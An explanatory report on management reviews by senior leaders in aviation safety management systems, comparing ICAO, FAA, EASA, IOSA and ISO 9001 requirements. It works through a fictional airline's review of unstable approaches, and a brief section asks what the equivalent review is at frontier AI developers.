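# Management review by senior leadership in aviation safety management and at frontier AI developers

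## What is a management review, and where does it sit in a safety management system?

A management review is a periodic assessment in which an organisation's top managers judge whether its management system works and decide what to change. In safety work, this is the system that should keep people safe. The managers cannot judge it from one accident or one product, so they have to look at the arrangements as a whole, for instance at whether staff still report hazards and whether the fixes managers ordered last year made any difference.

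Aviation has worked this out in more detail than most industries. Airlines, airports and aircraft makers run a safety management system (SMS), a formal set of arrangements for finding hazards, controlling risks, checking that the controls work and improving them. The worldwide rules come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency through which 193 states agree on aviation standards, and are set out in Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. A state that departs from one of the standards in the annex has to notify ICAO. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) explains how to apply the rules.

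### The four components

An SMS has four components. The first, safety policy and objectives, consists of a policy signed by the head of the organisation, a short list of objectives, and named people who are accountable for them. The second, safety risk management, means finding hazards and deciding what to do about them. ICAO defines a hazard as a condition or object that could contribute to an accident or incident, and safety risk as the predicted probability and severity of what might follow. For example, a badly lit taxiway is a hazard, and the risk is how likely two aircraft are to collide there and how bad the collision would be. The third component, safety assurance, means checking whether those measures work. The fourth, safety promotion, is the training and communication that staff need to use the system.

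Risk management and assurance form a loop. In risk management, an airline decides that a control, such as a new checklist, will reduce a risk to an acceptable level. It then checks, through assurance, whether the control has done so. If the risk is still too high, the problem goes back to risk management.

The management review belongs to assurance, under the element titled "continuous improvement of the SMS". ICAO lists seven methods there for finding out how effective an SMS is: audits, assessments of safety culture and of the SMS, monitoring of recurring events, staff surveys, management reviews, the evaluation of indicators, and the use of lessons from reports and investigations. Most of these produce information. In the management review, the people who control the budget look at all of it together to see whether the organisation is meeting its safety objectives and which way the overall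 trends point.

The binding SMS framework in Annex 19, as set out in ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), does not use the words "management review". It requires organisations to monitor and assess their SMS processes to maintain or improve the overall effectiveness of the SMS. The review appears only in the handbook, as one method an organisation may use and as a task its highest safety committee can take on. National and European rules add more specific duties for top managers.

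### From a pilot's report to the chief executive

Suppose an airline's pilots keep arriving at one airport too high and too fast, which pilots call an unstable approach. One of them files a report about it.

The report goes to the safety manager, who runs the SMS from day to day. The safety manager considers it alongside other evidence, such as flight data from the aircraft's recorders, and works out how serious the risk is. ICAO makes the safety manager answerable to the head of the organisation and advises that, where possible, they have no direct part in running the operation. One of its examples of a conflict of interest is a finance manager who is also the safety manager, since the two jobs compete for the same money.

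The safety action group, a working-level committee of managers and front-line staff, then chooses a remedy, which might be a new arrival briefing or an extra simulator session. The group makes sure someone carries it out, tells staff what came of the report, and later checks whether the remedy worked. For that check it needs a safety performance indicator, a measure it can track over time, such as unstable approaches per 1,000 landings. ICAO says an airline should have indicators for rare and severe events, for frequent and minor ones, and for the SMS itself, such as how well staff process incoming reports.

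The safety review board is the senior committee that oversees the SMS, one level above the action group. Its members are the chief executive and other senior managers, and the safety manager attends as an adviser. They would ask why the remedy took eight months, whether the same pattern shows at other airports, and whether the training department has enough instructors, rather than redesign the arrival briefing themselves. The management review most naturally falls to this committee.

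The safety review board includes the accountable executive (in Europe, the accountable manager), who is the one named person accountable for the SMS and is usually the chief executive. The accountable executive can delegate the running of the system but not the accountability for it. ICAO names three duties that cannot be delegated: ensuring that safety policies are appropriate and that staff know them, ensuring that there are enough resources, and setting the limits of acceptable risk. The accountable executive also has final authority over the operation, including the authority to stop it. Without such a person present, a management review would only be a briefing, because managers could learn that the training department is short of instructors but no one there could hire more.

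A serious risk does not have to wait for the next periodic review. Under ICAO's guidance, managers may accept risks only up to a level that matches their general authority over decisions and spending, and must refer larger ones to more senior managers. The periodic review covers what these referrals miss, especially slow trends and weaknesses in the safety management system itself.

The number of layers depends on the size of the company. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ran a voluntary pilot project before it made SMS compulsory for airlines, and its *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015) describes what the participants did. At large airlines, each division typically had its own management review committee under its most senior manager, generally a senior vice president, supported by a staff-level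 working group. Most large airlines also had a corporate committee of the division heads and the airline's most senior managers, such as the chief executive. Medium-sized airlines often combined the supporting work under a director of safety. The FAA thought that committees convened as needed might be enough for small airlines.

### Where the idea came from, and whom the rules cover

The management review comes from quality management and is older than the SMS. ISO 9001, the international standard for quality systems, dates from 1987 and requires top management to review the quality system at intervals. In the 1990s the Joint Aviation Authorities, an association of European regulators, included a related requirement in JAR-OPS 1, their rules for airlines. Each airline had to run a quality system and feed its findings back to an accountable manager. Those systems mainly checked whether procedures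 were adequate and whether staff followed them. The SMS kept the feedback to senior management and added a search for hazards that no procedure yet covered.

In March 2006, ICAO set a standard for states to require an SMS of every airline in international commercial service. Safety provisions for other parts of aviation were spread across several annexes, and international conferences in 2006 and 2010 called for a single annex. According to ICAO, its Council adopted Annex 19 in February 2013. The first amendment, applicable from November 2019, extended the annex to designers and makers of engines and propellers.

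In the United States, Congress ordered the FAA in 2010 to require an SMS of all "part 121" airlines, roughly the scheduled carriers and the large charter and cargo carriers, and wanted the final rule by July 2012. The FAA published it in January 2015 and gave the airlines until March 2018 to comply. In early 2012 there were 90 such airlines, a third of them with ten aircraft or fewer. To support the rule, the FAA counted 123 accidents in fiscal years 2001 to 2010 whose causes an SMS could have mitigated. It had first counted 172, but lowered the figure in response to comments on the proposal. Both figures are judgements in hindsight about what an SMS might have caught, which are weaker evidence than a measurement of what SMSs do.

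The FAA's 2024 rule, *Safety Management Systems*, extended the US requirement to charter and commuter operators, commercial air tours, and companies that build aircraft, engines or propellers to designs they own or license. It also covers companies that license out such designs. Congress had required part of this extension in a December 2020 law, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. For manufacturers that hold both the design and the production certificate, the law also called for a code of ethics and a confidential channel for employees to report hazards without fear of reprisal. Existing companies have 36 months to comply, so their deadline falls in 2027. The FAA had proposed 24 months for charter and air-tour operators but lengthened the period after receiving comments.

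The newest change is Amendment 2 to Annex 19, applicable from 26 November 2026. It extends the SMS requirement to certified heliports, to operators of remotely piloted aircraft on international flights, and to the maintenance organisations that serve those operators. It changes little for senior managers directly. They keep their direct accountability for safety, and the accountable executive still answers for an effective SMS. The first component is now titled "safety policy, objectives and resources", which explicitly mentions resources, such as money and staff, but adds no new duty by itself.

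More of the change falls on governments. ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), a set of slides for a regional meeting in Cairo, lists the state's supervision of individual companies among the upgraded provisions. States were previously advised to review each company's safety performance periodically. They must now monitor that performance and also assess the company's SMS. Top managers can therefore expect inspectors to look at whether the system works, as well as whether the company obeys each rule.

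The handbook has lagged behind, although ICAO planned a fifth edition for the last quarter of 2025. In *Report of the ICAO Safety Management Panel (SMP)*, Belshaw (2026) told the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations that publication had slipped to the first half of 2026 and that work was under way to publish it before November. In early November 2026, ICAO's safety management web page still described the fourth edition. This is weak evidence that the fifth had not been published, because the same page still referred to November 2025 as a future date.

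### Frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several have published a frontier safety framework, a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from those models, such as help with making a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. Typically the developer describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests new models for them, and commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a dangerous model. This closely resembles risk management in aviation. The counterpart to the management review, in which the most senior people check whether the framework itself is adequate and whether the company follows it, is less obvious. The main candidates are the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and Anthropic's Long-Term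 Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors.

### Audit, review, board oversight and release

People easily confuse the management review with three other activities, and the comparison between aviation and AI goes wrong if they run together.

In an internal audit, people independent of the work check that procedures exist, that staff follow them and that they are effective. ICAO suggests that auditors can check compliance by asking whether a procedure is documented and whether all the staff concerned use it consistently. To check effectiveness, they can ask whether users understand it and whether it achieves its purpose. An organisation too small to have independent auditors should consider bringing them in from outside. At the airline with the unstable approaches, an auditor might find that half the crews never received the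 new arrival briefing. The auditor's role ends with reporting this to the accountable executive and senior managers. In the management review, those managers consider the finding alongside the indicators and survey results, and decide whether the company needs another way of getting briefings to crews.

The board of directors provides oversight one level above the management review. Directors supervise the executives and can replace the chief executive, but they do not normally run the SMS. Aviation's safety review board, despite its name, is a committee of managers and is separate from the board of directors. Directors need to judge whether the executives are managing safety properly, and the results of the executives' management review are one of the better pieces of evidence for this. A board that hears about safety only after accidents lacks that evidence. Frequent board meetings cannot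 replace the management review if nobody below the board has pulled the information together.

In a release decision, an AI developer decides whether to deploy one particular model at one point in time. The nearest match in an airline's SMS is the sign-off on a change, such as new equipment or a new base. Under ICAO's guidance, staff describe the change, work out whom it affects, assess the hazards and write a plan with names and dates. The person with overall responsibility for the change then signs to confirm that it is safe to go ahead, and afterwards someone tests the assumptions behind it.

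In a management review, senior managers examine the company's method of assessing risk, which the person who signs off a change relies on. For example, they might take all the changes of the past year and compare what the assessments predicted with what happened. A release decision can look similar from the outside, since senior people also consider evidence and make a decision. But a company can follow its procedures for every release decision while its safety management system gets worse, if the tests behind those decisions are out of date or staff have stopped reporting problems. ICAO also warns that small changes often go unnoticed and add up to a considerable effect. Sign-offs will not catch this cumulative effect, because none of the changes was big enough on its own to need a sign-off.

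## What must senior leaders examine, and what must they decide?

The texts on how an airline's leaders should review safety differ in legal force. In the United States, the SMS rule is binding law. ICAO's handbook is guidance, as is much of the European material, but a European airline that departs from that material must show its regulator that its own method satisfies the law. ISO 9001 is voluntary and covers quality rather than safety, but it has the most detailed list of what top managers must review.

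### The agenda in ISO 9001

Clause 9.3 of ISO 9001 requires top managers to review the quality system at planned intervals. They must judge whether it is still suitable, adequate, effective and in line with the organisation's strategic direction, according to *ISO 9001 Management Review*, a guide by the consultancy 9001Simplified, updated in November 2026.

The first three words seem similar but have different meanings. Advisera's *11 key changes to implement for ISO 9001:2026*, a guide from another consultancy, illustrates them with a packaging company that had started making eco-friendly products. To judge suitability, its managers checked whether the system supported the new products at all. For adequacy, they checked whether the company's processes, resources and controls covered the new activities. For effectiveness, they checked results, such as whether products met their requirements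 and customers were satisfied. The company redesigned some processes and changed its controls on suppliers.

The clause then lists what the managers must consider. In the 2026 edition, the list is:

- the status of actions from earlier reviews
- changes inside and outside the organisation that affect the system, such as a new regulation or a new site
- changes in what "interested parties", such as customers, need and expect
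- trends in performance, under seven headings: customer satisfaction and other feedback; progress on quality objectives; the performance of processes and the conformity of products; failures to meet requirements and the corrective actions that followed; monitoring and measurement results; audit results; and the performance of outside suppliers
- whether resources are adequate
- whether actions to address risks worked
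- whether actions to take opportunities worked
- opportunities for improvement

The sequence is sensible because managers begin by checking whether anyone carried out the fixes they ordered last time. The clause requires "trends", so a single quarter's audit findings would not satisfy it, since managers need to know whether the same findings keep coming back.

The managers must use all this to decide on opportunities for improvement, changes to the system, and resource needs. The organisation must keep documents as evidence of the results. ISO lets the organisation choose how often to hold the review and does not require a dedicated meeting, so managers can spread it over several ordinary meetings if they cover the whole list. The clause also does not require an owner or a deadline for each decision, though 9001Simplified recommends both as good practice.

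The same guide illustrates such a decision with an invented company whose on-time deliveries have fallen from 96% to 89% in one quarter, against a target of at least 95%. Of the 22 late orders, 14 were waiting for final inspection, and for five weeks the inspectors had 20 hours available each week for 24 hours of work. The managers decide to train a second inspector, reserve four more hours a week for inspection during August and September, and check capacity weekly. They also decide in advance that the changes will have worked only if, in each of the two months, at least 95% of orders arrive on time and at least 98% pass inspection first time. Without the second condition, the inspectors could speed up deliveries by inspecting less carefully. The managers order a separate investigation of the other eight late orders, since they have no evidence that inspection delayed those.

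Much of clause 9.3 comes from a common template that ISO and the IEC, its sister body for electrical standards, use for their management system standards, with "XXX" where the subject, such as quality, goes. The template's July 2026 version, which the Japanese Standards Association publishes, has a shorter review clause. Top managers must consider earlier actions, changes in context and in interested parties' expectations, trends in failures, measurements and audits, and opportunities for improvement. They must then decide on improvements and on changes to the system.

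The template's review clause does not mention resources or whether actions to address risks worked, but ISO 9001 adds both. A separate clause of the template requires the organisation to provide the resources its system needs, but top managers do not have to discuss them when they review the system. They could therefore order improvements without ever discussing whether anyone has time to make them. Standards in other fields, including ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, start from the same template, so it is worth checking what each adds.

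### What the 2026 edition changed

ISO (2026) launched the new edition of ISO 9001 on 16 September 2026. The same day, Global ACI (2026), an international association of the bodies that accredit certifiers, announced a three-year transition from the 2015 edition. From 31 March 2028, certifiers may issue new accredited certificates only against the 2026 edition. Companies already certified to the 2015 edition can keep holding reviews under it until the transition ends in September 2029.

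The review clause changed only a little. In *Upcoming Changes in ISO 9001*, Mills (2026) found two differences between the 2015 list of inputs and the one in the draft of the new edition. The 2015 text required managers to take the inputs into consideration, whereas the draft requires the review to include them. The draft also adds changes in the needs and expectations of interested parties to the list. Mills, who has audited companies against the standard since 1996, thought that most certified companies were probably doing both already.

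9001Simplified found further changes in a marked-up comparison of the two editions, which is not an official standard. The 2015 edition had a single item for the effectiveness of actions on risks and opportunities, and the new edition has one for risks and one for opportunities. This is probably the most useful change for anyone who borrows the list for safety work. Under the combined item, managers could discuss a successful new product at length and say little about whether the company's risk controls had worked.

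The new edition also requires "decisions" where the old one required "decisions and actions". This apparent weakening is likely to have little effect, because the next review must still consider the status of actions from earlier ones. A decision to change the quality system also brings some follow-up, since according to Advisera the company must now consider how it will communicate the change, evaluate whether it is effective and review the results.

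Another addition requires top managers to promote "quality culture and ethical behavior". Mills points out that it requires no evidence beyond what a company already produces. Culture is also missing from the list of review inputs, so managers can cover every item on it without discussing whether staff feel able to report bad news.

### The US rule

The FAA's SMS rule, Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, starts with who is accountable rather than what they must review. Section 5.25 requires the accountable executive, whatever their other functions, to have final authority over the operations covered by the company's certificate and to control the money and staff for them. A vice president for safety who has to ask someone else for a budget would therefore not qualify.

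The same section gives the accountable executive five duties. The executive must ensure that the SMS is properly implemented and performing in all relevant areas, develop and sign the safety policy, and communicate it throughout the organisation. The executive must also regularly review the policy to ensure that it remains relevant and appropriate, and regularly review safety performance and direct any necessary action where performance is substandard.

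These two reviews depend on each other. Part 5 defines safety performance as what the company has achieved relative to its own safety objectives, so an airline with undemanding objectives could perform very well. Those objectives are part of the safety policy, so the executive also needs to use the policy review to ask whether they are the right ones.

Section 5.73 describes the assessment itself. The company must assess its safety performance against its objectives, and these assessments must "include reviews by the accountable executive". Staff can do most of the analysis, but the company cannot leave the executive out. The assessments have five purposes, which the airline from the previous section, with its unstable approaches, can illustrate:

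1. *Ensuring compliance with the company's risk controls.* Did crews receive the new arrival briefing, and did they use it?
2. *Evaluating the performance of the SMS.* Did the pilots' reports reach the safety manager promptly, and did anyone act on them?
3. *Evaluating whether the controls are effective and identifying those that are not.* Crews may have used the briefing faithfully while the rate of unstable approaches stayed where it was.
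4. *Identifying changes in the operating environment that may introduce new hazards.* The airport may be about to close a runway for repairs, for example.
5. *Identifying new hazards.* Analysts looking at the same flight data may find that crews are also braking late.

If the company identifies an ineffective control or a new hazard, section 5.73 requires it to return to safety risk management. Section 5.75, now headed "Continuous improvement", separately requires the company to have processes for correcting the deficiencies in safety performance that it finds in its assessments. The provision requiring the executive to direct action on substandard performance refers to section 5.75.

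The evidence comes from the data that section 5.71 requires a company to collect. The company must monitor its operations and their environment, audit its processes, evaluate the SMS, and investigate incidents and possible breaches of its rules. It must also run a confidential reporting system for employees and investigate hazards that outsiders report. The executive must designate managers who "regularly report" on how the SMS is performing and what needs improvement, but Part 5 does not specify which of the collected material the executive must see. Much of what the executive learns therefore depends on what those managers choose to pass on.

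The rule does not define "regularly" or set a number of months between the executive's reviews. The only fixed interval in its safety assurance requirements applies to companies that hold both the design and the production certificate for the same product, as Boeing does for its airliners. They must send the FAA a summary of their employees' confidential reports every six months. The rule does not require a meeting, agenda or minutes for the executive's reviews, but the company must keep records of the outputs of its safety assurance processes for at least five years and, on request, give the FAA the information that shows its SMS meets the rule.

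### What the FAA's guidance adds

The FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Aviation Service Providers* (Advisory Circular 120-92D, 2024) describes an acceptable way for airlines, charter companies and air-tour operators to comply with Part 5. The circular is not binding, and a company may comply in other ways. The FAA explains that Part 5 specifies what a company must accomplish but not how. Companies can adapt their methods to their size, but they must comply with every section that applies to them. For instance, a small charter company might hold the executive's review during an ordinary monthly meeting, but it could not skip the review just because everyone already talks every day.

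The circular's most useful advice for a reviewing executive is about poor results. The company should first find out whether people were using the controls as intended. If they weren't, perhaps because they had missed their training, ignored a procedure or been given the wrong tools, the company should correct that problem. If they were, the design is at fault, and the company should go back to risk management.

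At the airline with the unstable approaches, sending the new briefing out again would help if half the crews had never received it, but if all of them had used it, the airline would need a different remedy. An executive who sees only the rate of unstable approaches cannot tell which case applies. The review needs evidence about both whether people used the control and what the outcome was. This is why section 5.73 lists compliance and effectiveness as separate purposes.

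The circular also makes the managers who run a process responsible for assuring that it works safely. They know the process best, but this means some of the evidence reaching the accountable executive comes from people whose own departments are under review.

### ICAO, Europe and the airlines' own audit

ICAO says its manual deliberately focuses on outcomes to avoid being too prescriptive, and the manual has no list of inputs like ISO's. Under the manual, the safety review board should monitor how effective the SMS is, how promptly the company puts necessary risk controls in place, and how safety performance compares with the company's policy and objectives. It should also judge whether the company's strategies for reducing risk are working. The board is also responsible for policies and resource allocation, so its members are expected to make decisions as well as monitor.

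The European Union's rule for airlines, ORO.GEN.200, requires a management system with clear lines of accountability and a way to report compliance findings to the accountable manager. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes detailed "acceptable means of compliance" with the rule. For complex operators, normally those with more than 20 full-time staff, these provide for a safety review board of the heads of functional areas. The accountable manager chairs this board, while ICAO's guidance includes the accountable executive as a member.

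EASA says the board should monitor safety performance against the policy and objectives, whether the operator takes safety actions in good time, and whether its safety management processes are effective. The board should also ensure that the operator allocates the resources needed to achieve the safety performance it has set itself. EASA does not specify how often the board should meet.

Many airlines also undergo the Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) run by their trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which requires it for membership. IOSA's long-standing provision on management review is closer to ISO's than to the FAA's. An airline must review its management system at intervals of no more than a year to ensure it remains suitable, adequate and effective. The review must assess opportunities for improvement and the need for changes, including to the organisation's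 structure, reporting lines, procedures and allocation of resources. IATA's guidance suggests inputs such as audit results, findings from investigations and follow-up from earlier reviews. IATA revises the audit manual regularly, so the exact wording may differ in the current edition.

### The requirements side by side

| Text | Who reviews | How often | What they must examine | What they must decide or do | Records |
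| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 9001:2026, clause 9.3 (voluntary) | Top management | At planned intervals that the organisation chooses | Earlier actions; changes in context and in interested parties' expectations; seven kinds of performance trend; resources; effectiveness of actions on risks and on opportunities; possible improvements | Decisions on improvements, system changes and resource needs | Documents available as evidence of the results |
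| FAA, Part 5 (binding) | Accountable executive, as part of the company's assessments | "Regularly" | Safety policy; safety performance against objectives, for five purposes: compliance, performance of the SMS, effectiveness of controls, changes in the environment, new hazards | Direct action on substandard performance; correct deficiencies; return ineffective controls and new hazards to risk management | Outputs of safety assurance, for at least five years |
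| ICAO manual (guidance) | Safety review board, including the accountable executive | No interval set | Effectiveness of the SMS; timeliness of risk controls; performance against policy and objectives; success of risk reduction | Strategic direction on policy and resources | SMS records, with no set form for the review |
| EASA, means of compliance with ORO.GEN.200 (guidance under a binding rule) | Safety review board, with the accountable manager in the chair | No interval set | Performance against policy and objectives; timeliness of safety actions; effectiveness of safety management processes | Ensure appropriate resources | Management system records, for at least five years |
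| IOSA (condition of IATA membership) | The airline's senior management | At least once a year | Suitability, adequacy and effectiveness of the management system; detailed inputs only in guidance | Assess improvements and changes, including to structure, procedures and resources | Evidence of the review; guidance suggests agendas and minutes |

### A fixed agenda or a set of purposes

The ISO and FAA approaches to management review tend to fail in different ways. ISO prescribes an agenda and leaves managers to work out what it means for their organisation, while the FAA prescribes the purposes of the review but leaves open its format and how often reviews happen.

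An outside auditor can easily check the record of a review against clause 9.3 for missing items. According to 9001Simplified, certification auditors look for evidence that top managers carried out the review, covered every required input and documented their decisions. An attendance sheet or detailed minutes would not be enough by themselves. Still, a company can write a paragraph under every heading and record a decision of each of the three required types without anyone having thought hard about whether the system works.

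An inspector's job is harder when a rule states the purposes of a review. The FAA can ask an airline for evidence that the executive reviews safety performance, but it must also judge whether those reviews could have found an ineffective control. The open format suits companies of very different sizes and allows an executive to review a fast-moving problem every week, but it also makes it hard to say when reviews are too infrequent or too superficial. Airlines that take part in IOSA, though, must hold reviews no more than a year apart.

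Each text also covers something the other lacks. Part 5 does not require the executive's review to consider the status of earlier actions or whether resources are adequate, although the executive controls the resources and the company must keep records that could be used to trace earlier actions. ISO does not list new hazards as an input, and its review clause does not require managers to redesign a control that has failed, whereas Part 5 requires the company to put such a control through risk management again. An airline would do well to use both, with ISO's list as the agenda and the FAA's five purposes as the questions to answer under each item.

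### The executive reviews a system that he or she runs

In all of these texts, the people who review the system are also in charge of it. This makes sense because only they can commit the money and staff that the decisions need. They also answer for the results, which gives them a motive to find out about problems early.

The disadvantage is that the executive is judging his or her own earlier decisions. Suppose the chief executive of the airline with the unstable approaches cut the number of simulator instructors last year. The review would need to consider whether that cut explains why the extra simulator sessions started eight months late, and the chief executive, who made the cut, is the person best placed to raise it. The executive also signed the objectives that the company measures its performance against. The safety manager and the heads of department, who supply much of the evidence,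 all work for the executive.

Part 5 exempts a company with a single pilot, who does all the work needed for safe operation, from several requirements that make no sense for one person, such as having a confidential reporting system and designating other managers. That pilot must still assess safety performance and regularly review it as the accountable executive, despite also flying the aircraft and collecting the evidence. The review can be worthwhile, since a pilot who looks through a year's records may notice something that was not obvious on any one flight. But it cannot be an independent check, and the FAA evidently does not rely on it as one.

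Any independent check has to come from outside the management review. The ISO template requires organisations to choose auditors and conduct audits in a way that keeps the process objective and impartial, but it has no similar requirement for the management review, which uses the audit results. In US aviation, confidential reports let employees raise a problem without going through the manager who caused it. The large manufacturers' six-monthly summaries also give the FAA some of that information, whatever the accountable executive has concluded from it, though the companies write the summaries themselves. Part 5 gives the board of directors no role in the executive's review, so whether the directors see its results depends on the company's own arrangements.

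## How does a review turn safety data into a decision?

The airline with the unstable approaches illustrates a review from the first figures to the check on whether the remedy worked. The airline and all its numbers are fictional. Its safety performance indicator is the number of unstable approaches per 1,000 landings. ICAO uses unstable approaches as an example of a precursor, a fairly common event that usually ends harmlessly but can lead to something worse, in this case an aircraft running off the runway. An earlier warning sign in ICAO's example is a low percentage of pilots trained in stable approaches.

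### Setting the alert levels

The rate goes up and down every month, so the airline needs a way to tell an ordinary bad month from a real change. One method comes from ICAO's *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* (2013), the third edition of its handbook. The airline takes last year's monthly rates and calculates their mean and their population standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the rates scatter around the mean:

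SD = √( Σ(x − μ)² / N )

Here x is each month's rate, μ is the mean and N is the number of months. The airline then draws three lines on its chart, at the mean plus one, two and three standard deviations. In the new year, any of these conditions is an alert:

- one month above the +3 SD line
- two consecutive months above the +2 SD line
- three consecutive months above the +1 SD line

Last year's rates, sorted from lowest to highest, were 9, 9, 10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 13, 13, 14, 15 and 15. They add up to 144, so the mean is 12. The squared differences from the mean add up to 48. Dividing that by the number of rates, 12, gives 4, and the square root of 4 gives a standard deviation of 2. The lines are therefore at 14, 16 and 18.

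This year, the airline had 116 unstable approaches in 8,000 landings in January (14.5 per 1,000), 120 in 8,000 in February (15.0) and 148 in 10,000 in March (14.8). The count rose in March only because the airline flew more, and ICAO prefers rates to counts because of this effect. No month's rate was above 16 per 1,000, but all three were above 14, so the airline has an alert at the end of March.

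Three moderately bad months in a row can be stronger evidence of a change than one very bad month. If nothing had changed and monthly rates varied independently in a bell curve around 12, any one month would have about a 16% chance of exceeding 14, but three particular months in a row would have only about a 0.4% chance of all exceeding it. Over a year, each indicator would have roughly a 5% chance of triggering a false alert under the three conditions combined, so an airline with 20 indicators should expect about one false alert a year. An alert is a reason to investigate, and ICAO notes that managers may then decide to act or not.

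ICAO no longer gives the rule in this form. The 2018 edition of the handbook, which replaced the 2013 edition, still uses standard deviations, but its chapter on indicators leaves out the three conditions. In its example, managers may need to act once the trend goes beyond +1 or +2 standard deviations. ICAO adds that Annex 19 does not require an alert level for every indicator. Some national guidance still follows the older edition. For example, the Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority's 2025 circular, *Guidance on Development of AS SMS Manual*, uses the mean plus one, two and three standard deviations.

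Other companies use simpler rules. *Unleashing SPIs* (Pierobon, 2016) describes one used by the maintenance arm of the Portuguese airline TAP, based on an interview with Jorge Leite, its head of quality and safety. The company sets a yellow alert 10% off its target and a red alert 15% off, unless it has a better method for a particular indicator. If the fictional airline aimed to improve on last year's mean by 5%, as in ICAO's 2013 example, its target would be 11.4 and red alerts would start at about 13.1. January would have triggered a red alert immediately, but so would three months of last year. Transport Canada's *Airworthiness Manual Advisory (AMA) No. 571.101/1* describes this trade-off for equipment failures. If the alert level is too high, a major increase produces no alert, and if it is too low, normal variation produces too many.

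### The safety manager's paper

The safety review board meets in mid-April. The safety manager's paper fits on one page:

> *Alert.* Unstable approaches were 14.5, 15.0 and 14.8 per 1,000 landings in January, February and March. Last year's average was 12. Three months in a row were above 14.
>
> *Location.* The whole rise comes from one airport, where air traffic control shortened the arrival route in January. The rate there rose from 22 to 40 per 1,000. Elsewhere it stayed at about 10.
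>
> *Controls.* Nearly all crews use the new arrival briefing. Only 60 of the 240 pilots who fly there have done the extra simulator session, which was due by December.
>
> *Overdue actions.* Of 40 safety actions due by the end of March, 12 are overdue. Five of the 12 concern this hazard. They are the simulator sessions at our five pilot bases, and all five are waiting for instructors.
>
> *Request.* We request $240,000 for 90 simulator sessions, each for two pilots, and two contract instructors.

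US airlines can collect the flight data behind such rates through a voluntary programme called flight operations quality assurance. The FAA notes that it requires an airline to collect and analyse the data but not to correct anything, so someone still has to decide what to do. The information about the briefing comes from a line operations safety audit, in which trained observers rode in the cockpit on ordinary flights.

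The list of overdue actions makes the alert much more useful. The rates alone show only that something has got worse, and the fact that 30% of the actions are late could just mean that managers are busy. Together they suggest that the airline chose a remedy months ago and never finished carrying it out.

### What the accountable executive should ask

The accountable executive should first ask whether the rise is real, or whether someone has changed the definition of an unstable approach. Nobody has.

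Before paying for more simulator sessions, leaders need to know whether they work. At the problem airport, crews who had done the session made 25 unstable approaches in 1,000 landings, while the other crews made 135 in 3,000, or 45 per 1,000. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the keenest pilots may have signed up first.

The executive should then ask why the sessions are late. They are late because the same executive cut the number of instructors from six to four last year. The remaining four took eight months to train 60 pilots, and at that pace the other 180 would take two more years.

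The paper includes no measures to reduce the risk before the training is finished. The head of flight operations suggests that crews ask controllers for the old, longer route, which would cost about $30,000 a month in fuel.

The executive should also ask why the board is hearing about this only in April. One reason is that the indicator averages the whole network, which diluted the airport's much larger rise. ICAO suggests narrowing an indicator when managers need to understand a particular problem better. A separate indicator for this airport might have given an alert in January.

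### A complete decision

The board's minutes record this decision:

| Part | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| Action | Give the remaining 180 pilots the simulator session. Until they have all had it, crews ask for the longer arrival route. |
| Owner | Head of training for the sessions; head of flight operations for the route |
| Money | $240,000 for instructors and simulator time; up to $75,000 for fuel |
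| Deadline | 30 June |
| Test of effect | Below 14 unstable approaches per 1,000 landings in July, August and September |

The test starts after crews have stopped asking for the longer route, because otherwise the board could not tell whether the training or the route had lowered the rate.

If the sessions made no difference and the rate stayed near 14.8, with the same scatter as last year, the airline would have only about a 4% chance of passing this test by luck. But even if the average fell back to 12, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of the three months reached 14. So if one month reaches 14, the board should look more closely rather than conclude that the training failed.

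The safety management system also had an obvious weakness. Five actions were stuck for lack of instructors, and for more than three months nobody told the executive, the only person who could hire some. The executive therefore orders a second change. From May, the safety manager must report directly to the executive any safety action more than 30 days overdue for lack of money or staff. The heads of department responsible for the other seven overdue actions must give new dates by the end of April. If the rate passes 16 in any month before October, the safety manager will convene the board early.

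### The next review

In October, the board first reviews its April decision. The head of training reports that 236 of the 240 pilots have done the session and the other four are on long leave. Crews stopped asking for the longer route on 30 June. The rates for July, August and September were 12.7, 12.1 and 12.6, so the airline passed its test.

The board still looks at the problem airport separately. The rate there is now about 25 per 1,000, down from 40 but above last year's 22. More training seems unlikely to lower it much further, and the shorter route is still a hazard. The board closes the training action and asks the head of flight operations to negotiate a permanent change of route by December, with a new test for that airport alone.

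The board also checks the second change, the new reporting line. Since May, the safety manager has reported two stuck actions to the executive, and both now have the staff they need. This is only modest evidence that the reporting line works, because other stuck actions may have gone unreported.

### The same meeting, with the minute "noted"

Now suppose that in April the board receives the same paper and discusses it for just as long, but the secretary writes, "The board noted the rise in unstable approaches and the overdue actions."

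The airline has collected the data, calculated the alert correctly, put it before the right people and kept a record of the meeting, but the review has not produced a decision. Under the FAA's rule, the executive has reviewed safety performance but has not directed any action to address it. The board has also made none of the decisions on ISO's list, which covers improvements, changes to the system and resources. Resources matter most here because the head of training already knows what to do but cannot do it with four instructors.

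By October, those instructors have trained another 45 pilots, and 135 are still waiting. The rates for July, August and September are 14.9, 15.3 and 14.6. The safety manager can report another alert, but without a deadline or a test, the board can't judge whether anyone is late or whether a remedy has failed.

A board can reasonably decide not to act, for example because three months of data are too few and it wants to wait for April's figure. But the minutes should then record the reason, who will check the figure and when the board will look again. If they contain only the word "noted", a later reader cannot tell whether the board accepted the risk or just moved on to the next item.

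### Limits of the method

Ignoring the alert also makes the next one less likely, because ICAO's 2013 method resets the alert lines each year from the previous year's rates. Suppose this year ends with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 2. Next year's lines will be at 17, 19 and 21, so three months at 16 won't trigger an alert, although they would this year. A 5% improvement target would be 14.25, and the airline could meet it with a rate above this year's first alert line.

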